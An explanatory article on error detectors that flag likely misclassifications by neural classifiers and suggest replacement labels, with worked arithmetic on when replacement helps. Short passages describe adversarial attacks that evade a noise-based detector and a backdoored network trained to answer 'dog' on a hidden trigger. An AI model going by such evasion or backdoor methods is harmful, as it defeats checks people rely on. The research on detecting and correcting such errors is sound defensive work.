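# Error detectors for neural classifiers that also suggest a corrected label

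## What the detector does and how its suggestions are scored

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as handwritten digits into the ten numerals or medical scans into diagnoses. It learns from training data, which consists of inputs labelled with their correct classes. Even a very accurate classifier gets some inputs wrong, and once it is in use, nobody has the correct answers to check it against. An error detector is a second program that runs alongside the classifier and judges whether each prediction is probably wrong. Some detectors also suggest another class to replace a doubtful prediction. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and Gopinath, 2024) describes the output of such tools as a notification about reliability and, in some cases, advice on the correct label.

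The detector's suggestions are useful only if they are right often enough. How often they are right depends on their quality and on how many correct predictions the detector flags by mistake.

### From an image to a prediction

In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. When they gave it an image of a 6, it predicted "1".

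The image enters the network as a list of pixel brightnesses, and each layer computes new numbers from those in the layer before it. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write this step for a simple layer as σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies a nonlinear function σ to every entry. Training sets the values of W and b. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the vector a hidden layer produces for a given input is called that layer's activations.

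The output layer produces one raw number z for each class. The softmax function turns these into scores that sum to one by dividing the exponential of each raw number by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the raw numbers for the misread 6 are 5 for "1", 3 for "6" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. The softmax scores are then about 84% for "1", 11% for "6" and 0.6% for each of the rest. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, here "1", and "6" is the second-ranked label. The exponentials turn a modest lead in the raw numbers into a very large lead in the scores, which is one reason not to read 84% as an 84% chance of being right.

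A detector that works well on this image raises an alarm to indicate that "1" is probably wrong and gives a suggested label for the alternative class, which here should be "6". Xiao and colleagues call the suggestion "advice". Their detector, SelfChecker, derives it from the hidden layers. In the real network, the activations of the second and third layers did resemble those of 6s in the training data.

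### Who acts on an alarm

In the simplest arrangement, software replaces the prediction with the suggested label. Nobody checks the replacement, so a wrong suggestion goes to whatever uses the label next.

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, propose a more cautious fallback system, in which a supervisor ignores a doubtful prediction and starts a safe routine, such as stopping a self-driving car at the side of the street. This requires only an alarm, so a suggested label is useful only if the safe routine differs from class to class.

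The alarm can also go to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a system that passes a medical image to a doctor, and a customer-facing system that asks its user for more information before trying again. A doctor who receives a suggested label can first compare it with the classifier's original label instead of considering the whole list. This presumably saves time when one of the two is correct, but could mislead the doctor when neither is.

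### Four problems that need different answers

The misread 6 is a misclassification because the prediction differs from the true label, and the true label is one of the classifier's classes. A detector can therefore suggest the correct label, but it can't always find it. Weiss and Tonella show a digit that is clearly either a 1 or a 4, with no way to tell which the writer meant. Even an optimal model gets some such inputs wrong, and for them a detector can at best report the ambiguity.

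An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data and may belong to none of the classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the classifier predicts "cat", a detector would be right to flag the error, but suggesting "dog" would also be wrong. Softmax scores don't reliably identify such inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and found that the predicted class had an average score of 91%, higher than the 86% average for real digits that the classifier got wrong.

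The usual remedy, which Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, is to check first whether the input is familiar and only then whether to trust the label. Xiao and colleagues likewise assume that inputs resemble the training data and leave the check for unfamiliar ones to a separate tool that could run first. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because an unfamiliar input can still have a correct label. Weiss and Tonella's other awkward digit, for example, is a 4 in Roman numerals, which is absent from a training set of ordinary digits even though its true label is one of the classifier's labels.

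NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial input as one that an attacker has modified so that it stays similar to the original but the prediction changes to one the attacker chose. For example, an attacker could change the pixels in an image of a 6 too faintly for a reader to notice, yet make the network label it "1". The true label is still 6, so a correct suggestion exists. But an attacker who knows about the detector can shape the changes to get past it too, so a success rate measured on mistakes on unmodified inputs does not carry over to adversarial ones. Xiao and colleagues restrict their work to inputs that nobody has tampered with.

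The remaining problem is a wrong label in a dataset, such as a picture of a cat recorded as a dog. The tools for this task can look similar, but they correct the recorded label rather than a live prediction. Someone may then retrain the classifier on the corrected data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) flags suspicious training examples and proposes new labels for them. Across 19 test settings, the proposed label was the true class for between 39% and 93% of the wrong labels, with a median of 73%. Chaudhry and colleagues look for mislabelled medical images using hidden-layer features, the kind of signal SelfChecker uses. In one example, fine-tuning a network on the corrected data cut its test errors by 33.8%. Neither result measures how well a detector would correct a new prediction.

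Wrong labels also matter because every detector score treats the recorded labels as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. They estimated about 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In MNIST, they confirmed only 15 wrong labels among 10,000 test images. But one of the MNIST networks that Xiao and colleagues tested was 99.36% accurate, which leaves only 64 apparent mistakes. If the network disagreed with all 15 of those wrong labels, they would account for nearly a quarter of its apparent mistakes, and a detector that didn't flag them would get a lower score.

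### Scoring the alarm

Each prediction is right or wrong, and the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, which gives four counts. An alarm on a misclassification is a justified alarm, or true positive (TP). An alarm on a correct prediction is a false alarm, or false positive (FP). Silence on a misclassification is a miss, or false negative (FN), and silence on a correct prediction is a true negative (TN).

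The true positive rate, T, is the share of misclassifications that raise an alarm, TP / (TP + FN). The false positive rate, F, is the share of correct predictions that raise an alarm, FP / (FP + TN). An accurate classifier makes far more correct predictions than misclassifications, so a small F can represent more alarms than a large T.

Accuracy is a poor measure of an error detector. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, a detector that never raises an alarm is also right 90% of the time, a problem Hendrycks and Gimpel warn about. Xiao and colleagues, like many others, instead report the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP). This score ignores correct classifications that raise no alarm, and it reaches 100% only when the detector has no misses (FN) and no false alarms (FP).

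Published values are not always directly comparable. Xiao and colleagues count wrong predictions as positive, while the paper that introduced ConfidNet, one of the detectors they compare, counts correct predictions as positive, so ConfidNet gets different figures in the two papers. Pinconschi and colleagues also read the code of two detectors and found that the programs use the same names for rates they compute differently.

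None of these measures depends on the suggested label. The hit rate, h, measures how often the suggestion is correct, as the share of justified alarms whose suggested label is the true label. In a two-class problem it is always 100%, since there is only one other class to suggest. A random pick among the other classes would be correct about 11% of the time with ten classes and about 1% with a hundred.

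### When replacement pays

Suppose software replaces every prediction the detector flags with the suggested label. The net gain is the resulting change in the number of correct labels.

Take N inputs and a classifier with accuracy a. It makes N(1−a) mistakes. The detector catches N(1−a)T of them, and for N(1−a)Th the suggested label is the true one. Each of these hits adds a correct label. A justified alarm with a wrong suggestion swaps one wrong label for another and leaves the total alone. The classifier also makes Na correct predictions, of which NaF raise a false alarm. Each of those costs a correct label, with no exceptions, because a suggested label differs from the prediction by definition and the prediction was right. So

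net gain = N × [(1−a)Th − aF]

and replacement helps only if

h > F·a / (T·(1−a)).

A classifier with 90% accuracy makes 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 inputs. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%, close to the averages of 60.56% and 2.04% that Xiao and colleagues report for SelfChecker. It flags 600 of the mistakes and 180 of the 9,000 correct predictions. If its suggestion replaces the classifier's label on every alarm, the 180 false alarms turn correct predictions into errors. To raise accuracy, the suggestions must therefore correct more than 180 of the 600 flagged mistakes, a hit rate above 30%. At a hit rate of 50%, they correct 300, for a net gain of 120, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91.2%.

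With the same detector rates and an accuracy of 0.99, there are 100 mistakes, 60 justified alarms and 198 false alarms. The required hit rate is 198/60, or 330%. Even if every suggestion after a justified alarm were right, replacing the labels would result in 138 fewer correct ones.

| Accuracy of the classifier | Justified alarms | False alarms | Break-even hit rate | Net gain if half the suggestions hit |
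|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,200 | 160 | 13% | +440 |
| 90% | 600 | 180 | 30% | +120 |
| 95% | 300 | 190 | 63% | −40 |
| 99% | 60 | 198 | 330% | −168 |

Every row of the table uses T = 0.60, F = 0.02 and 10,000 inputs. The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, but there are fewer mistakes to correct as the classifier improves.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for a language model call that revises an earlier answer. The share of wrong answers that the revision fixes must exceed the share of right answers that it spoils, multiplied by a/(1−a), where a is the accuracy before revision. For a detector, the first share is T·h and the second is F. The multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. F therefore has an upper limit, however good the suggestions are. At 99% accuracy, a detector that flags more than one in 99 correct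 predictions lowers accuracy even if it catches every mistake and always suggests the true class. If T is 0.60, F must be below about 0.6%, even with perfect suggestions.

A detector's true and false positive rates vary between classifiers, so the hit rate needed in practice can be lower than the bottom row of the table suggests. On the digit network with 99.36% accuracy, SelfChecker had a false positive rate of 0.23% and a true positive rate of 62.5%. The formula gives a required hit rate of about 57% for these values, which is difficult but possible with ten classes.

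The condition also applies only to automatic replacement. A doctor who overrules a false alarm loses time but keeps the correct label, so for a human reviewer the share of alarms that are justified is more useful. In the example, this share is 77% (600 out of 780) when the classifier is 90% accurate, but 23% (60 out of 258) when it is 99% accurate. A reviewer who finds that about three in four alarms are false may well stop reading them carefully.

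Papers often report only the accuracy before and after replacement, which determines the net gain but not the hit rate. Reitich works through a published case in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after it revised its own work. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the revision corrected anywhere from none to nine of them and made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong. A detector's hit rate can be calculated if the numbers of false alarms and justified alarms are also known. The number of hits is the net gain plus the number of false alarms, and the hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of justified alarms.

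## Taking the suggestion from the output scores

The detector that needs the least extra computation uses only the softmax scores, which the classifier already produces. It raises an alarm when the top score falls below a threshold, and it suggests the second-ranked label. The misread 6 scored 84% for "1" and 11% for "6", so with a threshold of 90% the detector raises an alarm and correctly suggests "6". The method needs some labelled examples for choosing the threshold, but no second network or access to the hidden layers. Any more elaborate source of suggestions should therefore do better than this one to justify its complexity.

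### Overconfidence and the alarm

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the error-detection half of the method in 2016. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher top score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 50%. They measured 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes).

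Ten years later, the top score is still hard to beat. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared it with 18 other published detectors on photographs that differed from the training data. For ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, the top score had an average AUROC of 85.37%, higher than any of the 18. Their own detector, which adds a measurement from the last hidden layer, reached 85.45%.

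These figures describe how well the score ranks predictions, but a classifier can rank them well and still give its mistakes high scores. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel found an average top score of 80% for wrong predictions. Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on the same dataset. Of its wrong predictions, 75% had a top score above 70%, and 63% had one above 80%. They report an accuracy of 92.17% for this network, which means about 783 mistakes on 10,000 test images. An alarm that flags top scores below 70% would miss about 587 of them.

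A higher threshold catches more mistakes but also flags more correct predictions. Xiao and colleagues don't give the matching figures for correct predictions, so we can't tell how many of them a higher threshold would flag. If almost all correct predictions scored above 99%, a threshold of 95% could work well.

Shin and Kim explain why some confident mistakes go undetected at any reasonable threshold. The last hidden layer of ViT-B/16 produces 768 numbers, which the top score reduces to one. Around any given input, small changes in one direction of this 768-dimensional space alter the score, while small changes in the 767 perpendicular directions hardly affect it. An image can therefore be unusual for its predicted class without having a low score.

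Overconfidence harms the suggestion less, because the suggestion depends only on the order of the scores. For the misread 6, dividing every raw output by two before softmax lowers the top score from 84% to 49%, but "6" is still second, now with 18%.

### How often the second-ranked label is right

Published accuracies can show how good the second-ranked label is. In top-k classification, which Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Top-k Classification and Cardinality-Aware Prediction*, study in detail, an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the k classes with the highest scores. Top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy. The difference between top-2 and top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs whose second-ranked label is the true one, and the classifier got all of these inputs wrong. Dividing by the share of errors gives

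share of errors with the right second label = (top-2 accuracy − top-1 accuracy) / (100 − top-1 accuracy).

A classifier with 80% top-1 accuracy and 90% top-2 accuracy has the right label in second place for half its errors.

Researchers usually report top-5 accuracy alongside top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, but these two figures give only a range for how often the second-ranked label is right when the first is wrong. Suppose a classifier has 80% top-1 and 95% top-5 accuracy. Out of every 100 images, it misclassifies 20, and the true label ranks second to fifth for 15 of them. The second-ranked label is therefore right for at most 75% of errors. If it is right at least as often as each of the next three labels, it is right for at least about 19%. This range is too wide to tell whether the suggestions are any good.

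In theory, the true label should rank second in a high share of errors. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) analyses an idealized classifier whose scores are the true scores plus a little random noise. The chance that noise swaps the top two classes shrinks in proportion to the noise. The true class can fall to third only if two other classes already scored close to it, and the chance of that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the noise. So when the noise is small, nearly every error swaps the top two classes and leaves the true label in second place.

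In real mistakes, the top score is often far above the second. VGG-16 gave its top label a score above 80% in 63% of its errors, so the second-ranked label had less than a quarter of the top score. Such errors may occur because the network learned something wrong, in which case the true label could be anywhere in the ranking.

Training also affects how good the suggestion is. The usual objective, cross-entropy, penalizes a low score for the true class, regardless of which class comes second. Mao and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible classifier, getting close to the lowest possible cross-entropy also brings the top-k error close to its minimum. But the guarantee is loose, and a cross-entropy only 0.01 above the minimum still allows a top-2 error about 28 percentage points above the best possible. *Trade-offs in Top-k Classification Accuracies on Losses for Deep Learning* (2020)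 gives an example in which a network too simple for its data didn't learn the best top-2 predictions from cross-entropy. Objectives designed for top-2 accuracy did better, but made the first prediction somewhat less accurate.

Suggesting the correct label is harder with more classes. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, the closest alternative class was the true one for 77–93% of wrong dataset labels with ten classes, but for 39–65% with a hundred. These figures are for corrections of recorded labels, so only the direction of the difference applies to correcting a classifier's predictions.

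On ImageNet, the recorded labels can inflate the result. Many photographs show several objects but have only one recorded label. If a picture shows a dog next to a ball, the label may be "ball" while the classifier predicts "dog" first and "ball" second. The formula counts this as an error with a good suggestion, although "dog" was also correct. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) finds such cases among the labels that top-5 accuracy recovers and warns that this measure may overestimate performance. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) instead uses new labels that allow several acceptable answers per image. Second predictions were right significantly less often than first ones, and the accuracy of both rose together. This comparison covers all images, including those where the first prediction was right.

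Better classifiers may also make errors that are easier to correct. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) found in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that severe errors make up a much smaller share of errors as top-1 accuracy rises. If the remaining errors are mostly confusions between similar classes, the second-ranked label should be right more often, but their result does not measure this.

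Even an exact top-2 figure can differ from the hit rate, because it covers all errors and the hit rate covers only the flagged ones. Suppose the second-ranked label is right for 600 of 1,000 errors, and the alarm flags 600 of the 1,000. If the second-ranked label is right for all 400 missed errors, it is right for only 200 of the flagged ones, a hit rate of 33%. If it is right for none of the missed errors, the hit rate is 100%. The difference can be this large because the alarm selects errors by their top score, and a low top score may mean either two strong candidates or ten weak ones.

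### Why a good second label may still be a bad replacement

Mao and colleagues show that the best possible top-2 list contains the two most probable classes for the input. Suppose that in a large batch of ambiguous digits, 55% are really 1s, 44% are 4s and 1% are something else. An ideal classifier predicts "1" for all of them and ranks "4" second. When it is wrong, the second label is right 98% of the time (44 out of 45). But replacing "1" with "4" throughout would cut accuracy from 55% to 44%.

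The same holds for any alarm that depends only on the scores, if the scores match the real frequencies. The second-ranked label is then never more likely to be right than the first, so automatically replacing the first with the second doesn't raise expected accuracy at any threshold. Replacement can help only if the alarm flags inputs where the scores put the top two classes in the wrong order more often than not. This is the break-even condition applied to the second-ranked label.

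Replacing the label after every alarm corrects more labels than it spoils only if more than half of the alarms are justified, even with perfect suggestions. Detectors that raise an alarm when the top score is low can fall short of this. For Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier of film reviews as positive or negative, only 36% of alarms were justified, averaged over the possible true positive rates. If 36 of 100 alarms are justified, replacing all 100 labels corrects 36 and spoils 64, even though with two classes the suggestion after a justified alarm is always right. On CIFAR-10 the average was 43%. A stricter threshold may do better than these averages.

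### Adding noise to expose an attack

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) detect adversarial inputs by getting more information from the output layer. They measure how the scores change when random noise is added to the input. They conjecture that an attacker's changes are so specific to one image that the noise partly undoes them and moves the scores back towards the true class.

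Their detector adds random noise to the input many times and runs each noisy copy through the classifier. For every class z other than the predicted class y, it computes how much the gap between their raw output numbers changes:

change = [f_z(noisy input) − f_y(noisy input)] − [f_z(input) − f_y(input)].

Some pairs of classes always shift more than others, so the method subtracts each pair's average change on training data and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the result over the noisy copies. If this average exceeds the pair's threshold for any class z, the detector raises an alarm and suggests the class whose average exceeds its threshold by the most.

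Suppose an attacked image of a 6 has raw scores of 5 for "1" and 3 for "6", and noise moves them to 4.2 and 3.6 on average, changing the gap by 1.4. If genuine 1s show an average change of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standardized change is 4, well above a threshold of 2.5. The suggested label need not be the second-ranked one, because a class with a low score can still show the largest unusual rise. Classifying the noisy copies directly would not be enough. Roth and colleagues found that noise raised the true class's score faster than the others', but generally not far enough to make it the top class.

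Against a standard attack on ImageNet classifiers, the detector flagged 99.6–99.9% of attacked images and 0.3–1.9% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 93.8–99.1% of attacked images and 0.2–1.4% of clean ones. To suggest corrected labels, Roth and colleagues trained an additional classifier on the standardized changes from attacked images, so the accuracies below do not come from the simple rule alone.

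| CIFAR-10 network | Clean images, before → after correction | Attacked images, before → after correction | Attacker who knows the defence, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 96.2% → 96.0% | 2.6% → 92.7% | 56.0% |
| 7-layer network | 93.8% → 93.6% | 3.9% → 89.5% | 56.6% |
| 4-layer network | 73.5% → 71.0% | 14.5% → 67.6% | 56.5% |

The method is impressive at correcting attacked images, but it reduced all three networks' accuracy on clean images. It therefore provides no evidence that changes under noise can correct ordinary misclassifications.

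Corrected accuracy also depends on the attack. For the 7-layer network, it stayed at 92.9% under one attack that the additional classifier had not seen in training, but fell to 77.9% under another, the Carlini-Wagner attack. Roth and colleagues then tried an attacker who optimizes the changes over 100 noisy copies so that they still work despite the noise. Detection fell to between 71.4% and 81.3%, and the last column gives the corrected accuracies.

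They nevertheless claimed that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade the detector. But *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers later used a custom attack objective to expose flaws in the test when the attacker knows the system. These researchers argued that a test built for certain adversarial examples does not necessarily work for all of them.

### Offering several labels

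A detector can also suggest several labels instead of one. Conformal prediction turns the scores into a set of candidate labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set has more than one label, the detector can flag a possible error and suggest the set's labels other than the classifier's prediction.

The common version, split conformal prediction, needs n labelled examples that were not used in training. For each example, it computes 1 minus the softmax score of the true label, so a large value means the true label got a low score. It sorts these values and takes q, the value in position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated failure rate. For a new input, the set contains every class with a softmax score of at least 1−q.

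With 999 examples and α = 10%, q is the 900th smallest value. If q is 0.95, the set includes every class with a score of at least 5%, and the set for the misread 6 contains "1" and "6".

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1−α. This guarantee requires the labelled examples and the new input to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new input's value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places among all the values, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 900. A new camera or an attacker can break the assumption, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

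The coverage guarantee still holds when the classifier is overconfident, but the sets can become less useful. If the true label often gets a low score, q rises to compensate. At q = 0.995, a set includes every class with a score of at least 0.5%, and the set for the misread 6 contains all ten digits.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, easy and hard. A classifier with 95% accuracy could reach 90% coverage with sets that contain only its prediction, which would not help with any mistake. At 98% coverage, correct predictions can account for at most 95 percentage points, so the sets must contain the true label for at least 60% of the mistakes (3 of the 5 percentage points of error). In general, this minimum share is (coverage − accuracy) / (100 − accuracy) when coverage exceeds accuracy. This is the top-2 formula with coverage in place of top-2 accuracy, except that a set may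 contain many labels.

Someone still has to choose a label from the set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) provides experimental evidence that people can use the sets effectively. It also criticizes an earlier comparison with single predictions, in which the experimenters chose images to highlight cases where the top prediction was wrong or the sets were smaller. People who see images selected this way can't learn how reliable the top prediction normally is.

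*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. A doctor who receives two diagnoses knows how often such sets contain the right one, but not which of the two is more likely. Calibrated probabilities would show which is more likely, while the set may show more clearly that several labels fit the evidence. The paper also notes that it is still unclear how sets affect people's decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty.

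## Evidence that hidden layers can hold the right label

A network's output has only one score per class, so a hidden layer may contain information that the scores lose. If that layer still encodes the right label when the output is wrong, a detector could use it to suggest a correction. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) found that in up to about half of an image classifier's errors, a small classifier attached to an earlier layer had the right label. This finding helped inspire SelfChecker, but it is weaker evidence for correction than it first appears.

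### Attaching internal classifiers

An internal classifier predicts the label from one hidden layer's activations. Kaya and colleagues kept theirs simple so that they could follow the network's own progress with little interference from the added parts. Pooling first shrinks the layer's output by replacing each patch of neighbouring numbers with a mixture of their average and their maximum. A single layer then turns the resulting numbers into a score for each class.

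The experiments used four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56, a Wide ResNet and MobileNet) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each network had six internal classifiers, attached after the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its total computation, so each image received six internal predictions and a final one.

They trained the internal classifiers in two ways. In the first, they froze the original weights and trained only the additions, so the network's final predictions stayed the same. In the second, they trained everything together from scratch to minimize a weighted sum of the errors of all seven classifiers. The weight on each internal classifier rose from 0.01 to its layer's share of the computation. Joint training usually gives more accurate internal classifiers, but it produces a different network, so only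 the frozen version shows what the hidden layers of an existing classifier contain.

### Right labels that the output loses

The main example is VGG-16 with frozen weights on Tiny ImageNet. The network labels 59% of the test images correctly. For another 16% of images, which make up 39% of the network's errors, the final label is wrong but at least one internal classifier gives the right one.

These right labels are spread over the whole depth of the network. The first of the six internal classifiers was the earliest to get them right for 3% of all images, the second for 4%, and the third to sixth for 3%, 2%, 3% and 1%, respectively.

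Kaya and colleagues call this the destructive effect of "overthinking". They suggest that early layers recognize the most prominent object in a picture, and that later layers pick up details that mislead the final classifier. In one example, the first internal classifier recognizes a banana from its overall shape, while the final classifier focuses on the exposed top and predicts "ice cream". They found 46 images that only the first internal classifier got right. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on inspecting a few such pictures.

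The effect is much clearer in a network with a backdoor, meaning that a malicious trainer has taught it to misclassify any image containing a secret trigger. This network was trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final classifier 12%, so the right label was easy to read until late in the network. Accepting the first internal prediction with a score above 80% raised accuracy on these images from 12% to 84%.

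### Measuring disagreement between layers

Kaya and colleagues also used disagreement between the internal classifiers and the output as an error signal, which they call confusion. For each internal classifier, they add up the absolute differences between its score and the final score for every class. The result is 0 if the two sets of scores are identical and 2 if no class has a positive score in both.

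Suppose an internal classifier gives the misread 6 a score of 20% for "1" and 75% for "6", while the final scores are 84% and 11%. If the other digits score the same in both, the distance is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. To compute the confusion score, the method adds the distances for all six internal classifiers, subtracts the average total on the training data and divides by the standard deviation of the training totals. With a total of 5, a training average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the score is (5 − 3) / 2 = 1.

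For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the average confusion score was −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. Compared with the average correct prediction, only 5.5% of errors had less confusion, while 24% had a higher top softmax score. With thresholds set at these averages, an alarm based on confusion would therefore miss far fewer errors than one based on softmax. But the paper doesn't give false positive rates, so we can't tell which signal is better at the same number of false alarms.

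Confusion also doesn't suggest a label. It measures how far the internal predictions are from the final one, so six internal classifiers that all favour "6" can produce the same score as six that favour different digits.

### The objection from hindsight

Finding out whether any layer had the right label requires knowing that label. A detector in use doesn't have it and must choose among up to seven different predictions. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the first internal classifier is right on only 24% of images. Always using its label would correct the final classifier's errors on 3% of images but introduce errors on about 38%.

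If any right layer counts as a success, adding layers also raises the success rate by chance. If six classifiers guessed at random among ten classes, at least one would be right 47% of the time, since 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47. With 200 classes, the figure would be 3%.

The table compares these chance levels with the results. Kaya and colleagues report that counting an input as correct whenever any layer gives the right label would raise accuracy by 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet, apparently as averages over the four networks. The third column divides these gains by the average error rates to give the share of errors that would be corrected. The last column shows the average improvement they achieved with frozen weights and without knowing in advance which layer was right.

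| Dataset | Gain if any right layer counts | Share of errors with a right layer | Same share for six random guesses | Gain from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 points | about 53% | 47% | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 points | about 43% | 6% | 1.4 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 14 points | about 33% | 3% | 0.9 points |

The most quoted result, that hidden layers hold the right label for about half of the errors on CIFAR-10, is the least convincing, because random guesses among ten classes would do nearly as well. The result isn't necessarily luck, since real internal classifiers are much more accurate than random guesses and often repeat each other's mistakes, but the share alone can't rule luck out. On the other two datasets, the share does rule luck out, and the hidden layers clearly contain information about the right label that the output doesn't reflect.

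The last column uses a method called early exit, which goes through the internal classifiers in order and accepts the first prediction whose score exceeds a threshold. If none does, it takes the prediction with the highest score. Even with the best threshold, early exit recovered at most about a tenth of the gain available with hindsight.

Kaya and colleagues report that early exits raise accuracy by up to 8%. Their largest gain is for VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, from 58.6% to 63.4%, which is 4.8 percentage points, or 8% of the original accuracy. This result used joint training, and the sixth internal classifier in the jointly trained network reached 63.1% on its own, so most of the gain came from the change in training. With frozen weights, early exits reached 60.4%.

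Early exits miss many right labels because a threshold high enough to reject most wrong labels also rejects right labels with low scores. When an internal classifier was right and the final one wrong, the right label had an average score of only about 30%, compared with about 60% for other correct internal predictions.

### Whether the network uses what a classifier can read

An internal classifier learns its own weights from labelled examples, so it may combine activations in a way that the later layers never do. In that case, its success shows that the label can be predicted from the layer's activations, but not that the network had found the label and discarded it.

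To suggest a label, a detector can use information in the hidden layers that the network itself ignores. Whether the network uses that information therefore matters less than whether the right layer can be chosen without hindsight. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that have memorized wrong training labels, and finds that the true labels can still be recovered from their layers without changing the trained weights. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) finds that when new data differ from the training data, classifiers on intermediate layers are often more accurate than classifiers on the last hidden layer. Choosing such a layer in advance would avoid hindsight, but a layer that is more accurate on average may still be wrong on the particular inputs that raise an alarm.

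The logit lens avoids trained additions by applying the network's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer. If W is the matrix that turns the last hidden layer's activations into raw scores, the scores at layer l are W·h_l, where h_l is the vector of activations at that layer. Researchers mostly use it on transformers, which underlie current language models and whose layers all produce vectors of the same length.

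In some errors, a language model seems to have the right answer at a middle layer and then lose it. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) tested factual questions in several languages and checked whether the right answer, in English, had the highest score at a middle layer. In 17% of all cases, the right answer scored highest at layer 21 but the final answer was wrong. At layer 20, the figure was 9%, so the apparent number of recoverable errors depends heavily on which layer is checked. The matching rule was also lenient, since it accepted a fragment of the right answer.

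In other errors, the hidden layers don't hold the right answer. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) examined a model that answered a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another. At layer 25 of 32, where the two cases diverge, the first part of the right answer had a probability of 22.2% in the first format and 0.3% in the second.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) provides a broader count for a 12-layer language model predicting the next piece of text, using a version of the lens with a small trained adjustment for each layer. The final layer was right 39% of the time, and at least one layer was right 47% of the time. Choosing the best layer after seeing the right answer would therefore add 8 percentage points, which is 13% of the final layer's errors, even with thirteen predictions to choose from each time. Many texts have several reasonable continuations, so a low share here doesn't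 imply a low share for image classifiers.

The logit lens doesn't show what the network uses either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that the lens is correlational, and that an intermediate layer may not store information in the format the output layer expects. The lens can therefore miss a label that is present. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that when a word ranks highest at one layer, later layers may overwrite it.

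The format problem seems to be serious in image models. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) applied this kind of reading to the parts of vision transformers that correspond to image patches, and many models gave unexplainable or even inverted results. In a picture of an elephant, the patches showing the elephant should score highest for "elephant", but some prominent models typically showed the reverse pattern.

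The vector a vision transformer classifies from may be easier to read. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, applied the output layer of ViT-B/16 to this vector at every depth. After they trained the model further on blurred photographs, the right class ranked first at an earlier layer on new blurred photographs. But they calculated this only for images where the right class ranked first at some layer, and selecting those images again requires the true label.

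The largest recent estimate of unused information comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two such models about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 images. When a model called a red traffic light "green", they examined the activations for the part of the image containing the light. They applied the model's output layer to these activations at each layer to check whether "red" ranked above the other colours. A small trained classifier then combined the results from all layers to determine whether the evidence for "red" was present.

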